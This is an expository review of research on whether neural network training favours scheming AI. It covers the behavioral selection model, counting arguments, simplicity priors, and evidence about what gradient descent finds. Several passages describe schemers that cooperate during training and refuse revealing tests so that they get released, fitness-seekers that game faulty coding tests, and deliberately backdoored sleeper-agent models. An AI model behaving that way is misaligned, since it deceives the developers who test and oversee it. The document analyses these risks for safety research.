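Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, put simplicity in a wider framework. They treat an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour. To predict which patterns will survive, they draw a causal diagram in which the AI's actions lead to reward, reward gives the patterns behind those actions more influence once the system is in use, and this influence has further effects, such as more paperclips in the long run.

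Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible in their basic diagram. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to keeping its influence. A schemer wants something that its influence would later bring about. The third kind combines narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a grader in another, that together produce the same behaviour. As with the colour and shape classifiers, training scores can't separate the three, so which one training produces depends on the prior.

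Simplicity has a different effect here than in Hubinger's argument. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters than a large patchwork, but this favours fitness-seekers as much as schemers. Simplicity could even turn a schemer into a fitness-seeker. If a schemer never gets a chance during training to do anything but earn reward, the parts of the network that determine when it stops cooperating are useless, and removing them would make the model simpler. Hubinger's comparison leaves out this possibility because it measures only the goal, not everything the network needs to act on it.

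The intended goal is among the three only if the reward is flawless. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, a model that writes the code its developers wanted will fail those tests, while a fitness-seeker will find a way to pass them. The honest model then no longer has a perfect score, which breaks Hubinger's first premise but doesn't rule that model out. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models finish training without discovering tricks that would have earned more reward, and remain close to what they learned from text. They therefore compare the final motivations to a sample from the posterior instead of assuming that training will produce the highest-scoring ones.

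Developers also choose which models to release, and that choice can favour schemers even if simplicity doesn't. In a test that openly offers reward for harmful behaviour, a reward-seeker will accept and reveal itself. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it is trying to get released. Repeated testing could therefore remove reward-seekers but keep competent schemers, unless developers have another way to detect the schemers.

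Mallen and Shlegeris say their framework won't be much help if training is strongly path dependent. For example, a model that gets caught cheating a few times early in training may never try again, even when subtler cheating would be rewarded. In a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen says the framework also omits another important possibility, that an AI system may reflect on its own motivations and change them.

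## Counting arguments and which formalism applies to networks

Hubinger's simplicity argument compares the shortest goal that leads to scheming with the shortest goal that leads a model to do what its developers want. A related argument compares how many goals of each kind there are. Carlsmith sets out a strict version:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
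2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal.
3. So among models with high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse this version, because training may not choose evenly among the possibilities. In the "hazy" version he prefers, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves a substantial probability unless something about training would prevent it. He admits this isn't very principled, but it accounts for a large part of his estimate.

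### Counting programs and counting functions

Whether there are "more" schemers depends on what one counts. Suppose every program is a file of exactly 2,000 bits, and the computer ignores any bits a program doesn't need. An algorithm that needs 50 bits leaves 1,950 free, so $2^{1950}$ different files contain it. An algorithm that needs 70 bits has only $2^{1930}$ copies. Someone who picks a file at random is about a million times as likely to get the 50-bit algorithm. In general, an algorithm of $n$ bits takes up a share

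$$\frac{2^{2000-n}}{2^{2000}} = 2^{-n}$$

of all the files, which is its weight under the Solomonoff prior. Counting programs therefore gives the same result as weighting algorithms by their length.

Counting functions doesn't favor simple ones, because each function counts once, however many programs compute it. Counting goals on a list doesn't favor simple ones either, since "as many gold coins as possible" is one entry and so is a goal that takes a million bits to describe.

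### Would networks always overfit?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the strict counting argument to whether trained networks generalize. They usually do, but the argument implies that training should produce networks that overfit, meaning that they fit the training data but fail on new data. To do well on new data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can give almost any answers outside the training set, so there are more ways to overfit.

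The uniform count fails badly in a small example. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, and a Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^{1024}$ such functions. If a training set labels 512 of the inputs, $2^{512}$ functions still fit. As in the puzzle with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, these functions split evenly on every unseen input, so a uniform count gives 0 and 1 equal odds there, even if every training label copies the first bit of its input. A function chosen at random from those that fit has only about a three-in-a-million chance of getting at least 60% of the unseen inputs right.

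Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Networks trained on this problem generalize, even though about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions fit those examples and the proportion that get more than half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

Networks can overfit badly, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why ordinary training finds ones that generalize. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set but did about as well as chance on new data, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, these networks scored below 53% on new data, where chance was 50%, while ordinarily trained networks scored 98%.

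Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. They point out that the principle works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers design dice to land on each face equally often. The principle would also predict, if applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, that dice often end up balanced on a corner.

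One could reply that indifference should apply to goals but not to behaviour, because goals cause behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks have goals in this sense. They argue that a general-purpose planner with a replaceable goal is expensive, because it has to keep information that would be useful only for other goals. Networks trained as a whole for one task usually work better than networks assembled from reusable parts. (John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they ended up very modular.)

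Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue it in the way people fear. Belrose and Pope imagine hospital software that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They see no reason for it to pick a plan to blackmail the administrators, because a classifier trained on ordinary medical records wouldn't rate that plan as especially safe. This is a good argument about that design, but a system that chose plans by predicting their consequences could behave differently.

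### Hubinger's reply

In the discussion below the essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said he had never intended to count them. He counts programs, and this count gives the right answer about overfitting. Suppose a 50-bit rule produces all the labels in the Boolean example. A program that memorizes the training set must store 512 labels, so it leaves at most 1,488 of the 2,000 bits free. The rule appears in $2^{1950}$ files and the memorizing programs in at most $2^{1488}$, which favours the rule by at least $2^{462}$ to 1.

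Hubinger thinks a formalism that doesn't predict generalization is clearly a bad one for understanding networks. He also thinks generalization is the reason to worry about schemers. If training favors compact patterns over memorization, it might also favor scheming, because scheming is a compact strategy that fits all the training data.

His count of schemers can favour scheming even when no individual schemer is simpler than the intended model. Let $a$ be the length of the shortest intended goal, $l$ the number of bits needed to give a model some long-term goal, and $b$ the number needed to specify which one. Suppose that $a = 30$, $l = 20$ and $b = 15$. Every schemer then needs 35 bits, five more than the intended model. But there are $2^{15}$ schemers, and their combined weight is

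$$2^{15} \times 2^{-35} = 2^{-20},$$

compared with $2^{-30}$ for the intended model. Schemers are ahead by 1,024 to 1, because any setting of the last 15 bits gives a goal that leads to scheming.

One commenter pointed out that this assumes only one non-scheming goal earns high reward. A model's picture of the world might contain many things almost perfectly correlated with reward, and aiming at any of them could work just as well. With 1,024 such goals of 30 bits each, the odds in this example would be even. Hubinger agreed that he had simplified, and defended the simplified model as a way to show that counting is consistent with generalization. Comparing schemers with one perfect model also leaves out the possibility that some of the extra non-scheming goals are slightly wrong but not dangerous.

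The counting argument also requires a model that understands training and can plan around it. Another commenter accepted that counting is evidence against a network acquiring these abilities, but argued that discussions of very capable AI already assume them. The argument therefore applies to a capable planner whose goal is still undecided, and is much weaker if the model acquires its goal while learning to plan.

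### Programs or parameters?

Belrose objected that training adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, and doesn't search through programs. She concluded that the Solomonoff, speed and circuit priors don't apply to neural networks.

Hubinger said he could easily restrict the count to algorithms of a fixed size, and usually does. Belrose asked for an example. The 2,000-bit files are one, since they all have the same length and short algorithms still have more copies. A fixed size therefore doesn't defeat the argument on its own. It is harder to establish whether a simple algorithm leaves weights free in a real network, as a short program leaves bits free in a file. Fixed running time is a bigger problem for speed priors, because a network does roughly the same amount of calculation for each output whichever function it has learned. Its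 number of layers limits how many steps it can run in sequence, but algorithms within that limit gain nothing by being faster.

Hubinger and Belrose also disagreed about whether his count relies on indifference. He derives the preference for short programs from fair coin tosses, which produce all bit strings of the same length with equal probability. Belrose thought it misleading to call the result indifferent when it favours short programs so strongly. The derivation is standard, but her point matters for alignment arguments because indifference between bit strings leads to a strong preference for some algorithms over others.

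Both sides made substantial concessions. Hubinger accepted that Solomonoff induction is wrong about networks in many ways and that he has no airtight argument that deception is likely. He said he would be happy to count settings of a network's parameters, but that nobody understands them well enough to do this effectively. A critic pointed out that many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, and asked how his 2022 talk could then have said there was essentially one model with the intended goal built in. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level.

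Hubinger also softened his claim about the experimental evidence. In *Sleeper Agents*, he and his colleagues deliberately trained models to behave deceptively and then tried to remove the behaviour. He had said the paper disproved the idea that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. After critics pointed out that the deception hadn't arisen naturally, he agreed that "disproved" might be too strong, but still considered the paper the best evidence available.

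Belrose conceded that a learner using the Solomonoff prior might well produce schemers, and took this as a reason not to model training with that prior. She also accepted a calculation that weights functions by how often a network's random starting weights produce them. She wouldn't call it a counting argument, because it uses the actual distribution of weights and doesn't need the principle of indifference. Theorists can already describe this distribution for very wide networks. Hubinger said this calculation was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, though he thought it would be hard to connect to something as high-level as deception. Belrose replied that she had never seen anyone make such an argument about scheming.

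The two largely agree about which calculation would be relevant, but nobody has done it. Wentworth took a position between them. He thought Belrose and Pope had refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument, and that a version based on compression works. However, he doubted, though with low confidence, that a general-purpose planner is a compact solution for current network designs.

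### What should someone believe without the calculation?

Carlsmith replied that failing to predict generalization doesn't make the hazy argument unreasonable. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Without knowing Bob's tastes, most people would give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Now suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and Bob turns out to have played golf last week. Going by the numbers, one would have guessed the cinema, but that wrong guess isn't much of a reason to change one's mind about the restaurant. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to expect some overfitting before anyone had tested it.

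He also asked what should replace indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems natural to start by suspecting them all equally, even though nobody set up a random process, like a die roll, to choose the murderer.

The restaurant example works only if Bob's choice of activity is no evidence about his taste in food. Generalization, by contrast, is evidence that training is strongly biased toward some functions over others. Carlsmith agreed that this could be evidence against schemers, but only if whatever makes networks generalize also works against scheming. A bias toward simple functions is an obvious candidate for what makes them generalize, but it might favour schemers.

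Belrose and Pope argued against this route with a second parody. In it, a network that overfits could give the same answer to everything outside the training set. That behavior is very simple, so a preference for simplicity should also lead to overfitting. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant answer doesn't seem simple overall. The 2,000-bit files support his answer, because such a program would have to store the training labels or contain the rule along with a list of where to apply it.

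Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their reductio can't justify a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They would need to show that the biases of training actively work against schemers, and the essay only sketches reasons to think they do. Carlsmith said good evidence of this kind would quickly outweigh any counting argument, and he would then happily give counting arguments less attention.

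### Bertrand's paradox

In 2026, another critic compared counting arguments to a nineteenth-century puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle, and the puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. Three ways of choosing the chord at random give three different answers.

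| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point falls in the third of the circle farthest from the first | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | The point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | The midpoint is within half a radius of the centre | 1/4 |

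Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different things. The critic argued that "a random AI" is as undefined as "a random chord" until someone specifies how to choose it. Counting goals replaces a complicated system with one feature of it, which can distort proportions as a Mercator map does when it makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The result in the Boolean example also depends on what is counted. Counting functions gives even odds for the output on each unseen input, while counting programs makes the simple rule almost certain.

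One reply was that the choice of space hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare in almost any space not designed to favour them. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Something can be very rare among the possibilities and still be a common result of selection. For example, the critic suggested that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce something without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

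The commenter who made this reply agreed that the outcome depends mostly on the details of training. In the commenter's illustrative numbers, a random network that happened to be superintelligent would have almost no chance of being friendly, but training on human text might raise this to about 20% and later training to about 50%. If training can change the odds that much, the original count is very weak evidence about the final model. The critic conceded that counting provides some evidence, but thought it deserved less weight the further it is from how developers actually train these systems.

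Another commenter complained that Bertrand's paradox would rule out assigning probabilities to anything unfamiliar. The critic denied this, and claimed only that uniform counting is a poor way to choose a prior and can lead to overconfidence. The objection is less severe for neural networks than for chords. Bertrand's question has no single answer because it doesn't specify how to draw the chord, but developers know how their software sets the initial weights and how each training step changes them. The probability of getting a schemer from a given training setup is therefore well defined, even though nobody can yet calculate it.

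## Whether network weights encode a preference for short descriptions

Short algorithms appear in more of Hubinger's 2,000-bit files because the bits an algorithm doesn't use can take any value. Belrose objected that training adjusts weights rather than searching through files. Hubinger's argument applies to networks only if weights have something like spare bits, so that a simple function leaves many weights free to vary and takes up more of the space of possible weights. Researchers can sample this space directly for small networks and have proved some theorems about larger ones.

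### Padding programs and padding weights

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) compares the two cases. Among programs of equal length, like the 2,000-bit files, a function whose shortest program has $K$ bits has a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, because the remaining "garbage bits" are unused.

A Bayesian learner that starts with this prior has the same kind of guarantee as Solomonoff's predictor: if a $K$-bit program produced the labels, its total loss is at most about $K$ bits. The guarantee still applies if the source of the examples changes, such as when a classifier of outdoor photographs has to switch to indoor ones. A similar guarantee holds with limited time and memory, but only relative to programs that can run within those limits.

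For a network, volume takes the place of the number of programs. Suppose the weights are equally likely to lie anywhere in a region of volume $V$, and let $V_\epsilon$ be the volume of the weights whose predictions match those of some good predictor to within $\epsilon$ on every input. The cost of that predictor in bits is

$$C_\epsilon = \log_2 \frac{V}{V_\epsilon}.$$

$C_\epsilon$ is about 20 bits for a predictor that fills a millionth of the region and about 40 bits for one that fills a trillionth. Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner's expected total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most $C_\epsilon$ plus $\epsilon$ per example.

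This result holds for any model with adjustable parameters, even a polynomial, so it doesn't establish a preference for short programs. Such a preference would require $C_\epsilon$ to be close to $K$. Bushnaq thinks it is roughly true that functions with large volumes have short programs, because a computer can simulate a network. But he thinks the converse, that functions with short programs have large volumes, is probably false for networks in general. Many kinds of model can't simulate a computer, so some functions with short programs have no volume.

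Transformers that write out intermediate steps can imitate a computer, and Bushnaq originally expected the converse to hold for them. *From SLT to AIT* explains why he couldn't prove it. Unlike garbage bits at the end of a file, unused weights still take part in a network's calculations, and it is hard to design a network in which they do no harm whatever their values. In his attempts, the number of bits needed was a multiple of the program's length. Changing the programming language adds only a fixed number of bits, but this overhead would keep growing with the program. If a program of length $K$ needed $2K$ bits, a 20-bit difference between two functions would become a 40-bit difference.

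### An upper bound without a lower bound

There is a short proof that functions with high probability have short programs. Computers store weights with finite precision, so each function $f$ has a definite probability $P(f)$ under random weights. A program can work out these probabilities and assign each function a codeword of about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits. To compute $f$, it then needs only the codeword and a description of the network and of how the weights are chosen. If that description takes $c$ bits, then $K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + c$, which rearranges to

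$$P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}.$$

This is the Levin bound that Carlsmith suspected of being trivial. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, use a practical version of it,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b},$$

where $\tilde{K}$ is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. This version has several conditions. There must be many possible functions and far more settings of the weights than functions, and the map from weights to functions must be nonlinear. The map must also be much simpler than a typical function, and most of its outputs must not be pseudorandom, because the substitute would wrongly score such outputs as complex.

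Large networks easily meet the condition about the map. The network's description grows logarithmically with the number of inputs $n$, while a typical function of $n$ bits takes about $2^n$ bits to describe. With seven inputs, however, a full table of outputs takes only 128 bits, and the network's description could easily be longer. The Levin bound would then be at least 1, and therefore uninformative, for nearly every function.

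More fundamentally, the bound is only an upper bound. The proof doesn't depend on what the network can compute, so the bound would hold even for a network that could compute only linear functions, which could never learn most of the patterns that short programs can produce. To show that random weights resemble the Solomonoff prior, one would also need a lower bound, with $P(f)$ never much less than $2^{-K(f)}$.

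Without a lower bound, the theorem can't show which of two models is more likely. Suppose a schemer takes 280 bits to describe and an honest model takes 300. The upper bound on the schemer's probability is about a million times as high, but the schemer could still be less likely if its actual probability is far enough below its bound and the honest model's is close to its bound.

Ordinary networks can't satisfy a general lower bound. Copying a string of bits takes a very short program, but in a simple feed-forward network each output bit has its own weights, so the network must learn to copy each position separately. If the training examples are all odd numbers in binary, the last bit is always 1, so the network can fit them without connecting its last output to its last input. It then fails on even numbers. A short program can also repeat a step billions of times, which a network with a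 few dozen layers can't do.

There are partial lower bounds. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) argues that a typical network that fits the training data will generalize if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Here the narrow network's size takes the place of program length. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a statistical result that functions produced by random sampling usually have probabilities close to the upper bound on a logarithmic scale. Some simple functions could still almost never turn up in a sample.

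### Measuring the prior of a small network

Ebtekar and colleagues recast their number puzzle as a toy model of evolution, in which each creature is born computing some function and survives only if it gives the right answers. They argue that in real creatures, simple circuits would make simple functions more common than complex ones from the start, so the survivors would do better than chance on new numbers.

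To measure the starting distribution, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. They counted how often each function appeared. The network can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions of seven bits.

A few functions appeared very often. The probability of the $r$-th most common function was close to

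$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

so the most common one appeared about once in 89 draws and the thousandth about once in 89,000. This formula has no adjustable numbers. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so.

All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. This measure misses short programs that produce irregular outputs, and it depends on the order in which the researchers list the inputs, which isn't a property of the function. But common functions also tended to have short Boolean formulas, so the result doesn't depend entirely on one measure.

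The researchers also used the prior to calculate a limit on a network's errors. Let $P(U)$ be the probability that random weights label all $m$ training examples correctly. If training draws a function at random from the posterior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected error rate $\varepsilon$ on new data satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

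For 10,000 handwritten digits sorted into two groups, the limit was 13.4% for a convolutional network whose actual error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the limit was 48.5% and the actual error was 32.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. The limits are loose, but they rose along with the actual error when the researchers replaced more labels with random ones. These results don't establish whether training draws from the posterior.

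### Weakening the bias

Valle Pérez and colleagues couldn't vary the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalized. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened the bias by varying $\sigma_w$, the spread of the random weights. Their networks' units apply the tanh function, which levels off for large inputs. When the spread is small, such a network is in an "ordered" regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. When the spread is large, the network is "chaotic", so small differences between inputs grow and similar inputs often get different outputs.

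The effect depends on two quantities that pull in opposite directions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With $\sigma_w = 1$, the researchers found almost this pattern. If each function's probability is proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$ instead, the total for level $K$ is proportional to

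$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, random weights would produce a function of complexity 120 about 1,000 times as often as one of complexity 20.

With $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that random weights produced them far more often overall.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalized much better than those with $\sigma_w = 8$. The networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with $\sigma_w = 8$ typically learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the $2^{64}$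 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

In another test, the researchers discarded every solution above a chosen level of complexity. Raising this limit above the target's complexity made the learner that chose evenly among solutions steadily worse. It hardly affected networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, because they rarely found solutions more complex than the target.

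Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs showed a similar pattern. Their errors increased with $\sigma_w$, and on the digits the networks more biased toward simplicity lost some of their advantage when the researchers corrupted the labels. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the researchers estimated complexity from how densely packed the boundaries between classes were.

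This is strong evidence that a bias towards simple functions helps networks generalize, because they generalized worse when the researchers weakened the bias. The test doesn't fully isolate the bias, since $\sigma_w$ also determines where training starts. However, in the Boolean experiments, Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the functions that training found by combining the measured prior with how well functions of each complexity fit the target.

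Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks generalize at all from the question of what makes one good network better than another, and they address only the first. They suggest that much recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds. Alignment arguments usually compare two models that would both perform well, which is closer to the second question.

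### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay could favour short programs even if random weights don't. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that small weights and short programs are closely connected in looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain a little memory each time. Looped transformers can run any program, unlike a transformer that makes one pass through a fixed number of layers.

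In Musat's theorem, every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to some maximum size. The norm is $\|\theta\|_p^p = \sum_i |\theta_i|^p$, which for $p = 2$ is the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay reduces. The smallest norm of any looped transformer that computes $f$ satisfies

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. If every nonzero weight has size $\delta$, the left side is simply the number of nonzero weights. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right side is about 50,000.

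The network needs fewer nonzero weights than the program has bits because the position of a weight also carries information. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, specifying which one is nonzero takes about 20 bits. Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights, then adds a small circuit to read the pattern and another to run the program, so a short program gives a network with a small norm. Conversely, a list of the nonzero weights and their positions, combined with a simulator, is a program for the function the network computes, so a network with a small norm gives a short program.

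It follows that, with a suitable amount of weight decay, the network with the lowest possible training loss (including the penalty) compresses the data about as well as the most probable hypothesis under the Solomonoff prior. The ratio of the two total lengths approaches 1 as tasks become more complex, but the absolute difference can still be large. A 1% difference in a million bits is 10,000 bits, which could easily outweigh a difference of 20 or even 1,000 bits between two goals. At a complexity of a million bits, making the program 20 bits shorter reduces the right side of the formula by only about one part in 50,000.

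The theorem also covers only global optima, the best possible settings of the weights, and does not establish whether training reaches them. It therefore supports the idea that training returns the peak of the posterior, but only if the optimizer can find that peak.

Musat found no similar support for the idea that training returns a random draw. Suppose the weights of a looped network are chosen independently at random, and the network is made ever larger. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost every network is too sparse to produce any output. By contrast, the Solomonoff prior gives short working programs a fixed, nonzero share of the probability.

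Assigning probabilities directly according to the norm doesn't work either. There are roughly $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs of a million bits. If each extra unit of norm halves a function's probability, a function of that complexity still has a probability of about $2^{-50{,}000}$, so the probabilities add up to far more than 1. A steeper penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the number of programs eventually grows faster than their probabilities shrink.

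Musat considers it unlikely that common priors over weights match the universal prior, though he calls these results partial and leaves some cases open. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias towards simple functions in networks without loops, which can't run every program. Nobody has shown that random weights produce a matching bias in networks that can.

### Circuit size instead of program length

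For networks without loops, the number of gates in a circuit may be a better measure of complexity than program length. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. A simplified version of Jacot's complexity measure is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \times (\text{sensitivity of the output to } \theta_i),$$

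so a large weight adds little if changing it barely affects the output. Ordinary weight decay, by contrast, takes no account of a weight's effect.

When $R$ is small, most of the connections can be removed without changing the output much. Keeping about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ of them holds the error below $\epsilon$, and these can be turned into a small circuit. In the other direction, Jacot proves that small circuits can be combined into a network with low complexity.

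The match isn't exact. Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimizing a measure like $R$ might produce a circuit with a million gates when 1,000 would do. Jacot's measure also favours smooth functions, so it disfavours a sudden jump from 0 to 1 even though a circuit can compute one easily.

A network that minimized this measure would be closer to the circuit prior than to Solomonoff's. Because circuits have no loops, Jacot expects small circuits to predict worse than short programs on tasks where a program's running time is much longer than its description.

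Jacot's approach could eventually help explain how training finds simple solutions. No known method for finding the smallest circuit is much better than brute force. But Jacot shows that when halving the error takes more than four times as many gates, the average of several functions is not much harder to compute than the functions themselves. This property is a form of convexity, which often lets gradient descent find the best solution. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent can find nearly minimal circuits, but hasn't yet done so.

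### Training directly for short descriptions

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) add description length directly to the training objective. They show that a transformer's weights can act as an interpreter for a program stored in its input, so they can choose a code in which the network's description is at most a constant longer than the program. As the network's resources grow, the best solution under such an objective compresses any data set as well as possible, again up to a constant.

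Their code needs the layers to share weights, because otherwise their limit on the description length grows with the number of layers, even if the program stays the same. They also designed a version that gradient descent can optimize. This version encourages weights to cluster around a few common values, because such weights take fewer bits to describe.

One experiment used parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A very short program can do this for strings of any length, but transformers often fail on strings longer than those they trained on. The experiment compared networks that started from random weights with one whose starting weights were compiled from a program.

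| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | Not reported | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Fit and description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | Fit and description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled weights score much better on the objective and are the only ones that generalize, but training from random weights ended with a description more than 3,000 times as long as theirs. Adding a preference for short descriptions to the objective was not enough to make the optimizer find one, at least on this task.

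To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network only to copy its input, and saw the same problem. In the solution they had set by hand, the weights formed several tight clusters, but during training the clusters merged into a single broad one. They suspect this merging is partly why training missed the short solution, and suggest looking for optimization methods that keep the clusters apart.

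## Whether gradient descent finds the solutions that the prior favours

A prior ranks the possible solutions, but gradient descent has to reach one in small steps from its starting point. In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, the training objective rewarded short descriptions and a very short one existed, yet training from random weights never came close to it. Training can therefore fail to find the solution that a prior ranks first.

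### A short rule that training can't find

Parity is useful here because theorists can analyse it. Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and someone has secretly chosen 50 of the positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. Specifying the hidden positions takes

$$\log_2 \binom{100}{50} \approx 96 \text{ bits},$$

and the rest of the rule is a short program that counts ones. Storing the labels of 300 examples in a table would take 300 bits, so a Solomonoff prior favours the rule over the table by roughly $2^{200}$ to 1. A circuit prior should favour it too, because 49 exclusive-or gates are enough to compute it.

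The rule is easy to find with linear algebra. Each position has an unknown that equals 1 if the position is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each example provides a linear equation in these 100 unknowns, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. About 110 random examples almost always leave only one solution.

Gradient descent from an ordinary random start fails because a nearly correct rule does no better than chance. If a network uses 49 of the 50 positions and ignores the last, its output matches the label on exactly half of all inputs. It gets no sign that it is one position away from a perfect score. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) gives a bound on how little the gradient reveals. For parities of $d$ bits, the variance of the gradient across the possible hidden sets is at most

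$$\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $G$ limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 100 bits, the choice of hidden set typically changes the gradient by no more than about $10^{-15}$ of $G$. Rounding errors in the arithmetic that networks normally use are much larger than that.

Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that any method that learns only from approximate averages over examples needs exponentially many such averages to learn some parity. But the hard parity can depend on the method, and the proof assumes an adversary chooses the errors in the averages. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) removes both limitations for networks with one hidden layer. The networks start from Gaussian random weights, and training adds Gaussian noise to each step. For any fixed parity over a large enough set of bits, the network almost certainly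 learns nothing useful unless its size or the number of steps is exponential in the size of that set.

Fifty-one hidden units can compute a parity of 50 bits exactly, so the network is large enough for the task. But the constants in the theorem are too loose to guarantee anything about a hidden set of only 50 bits. For sets containing about half the bits, Shoshani and Shamir cite a 2022 proof by Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera, which assumes certain symmetries in the training algorithm.

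Parity can become learnable when these conditions change. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient descent with small batches can learn it from a carefully constructed starting point. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020), some of the inputs are not uniformly random, which gives the relevant bits a large gradient. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) breaks the task into intermediate steps. The failure therefore depends on a particular combination of network, starting point and data, though that combination is fairly ordinary.

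### Does every solution need a path?

Parity also came up in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a debate between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob about slides from a talk that Bushnaq gave before writing *From SLT to AIT*. In the slides, Bushnaq argued that fitting a large network with gradient descent roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, because simple functions take up far more of the space of weights than complex ones.

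Hänni objected that local search can miss simple ideas. For example, people can think of a wheel, but evolution has trouble producing one because it works by small changes. Hänni gave hidden parity as a similar example for networks, and thought gradient descent probably couldn't produce most mathematical concepts at any feasible scale.

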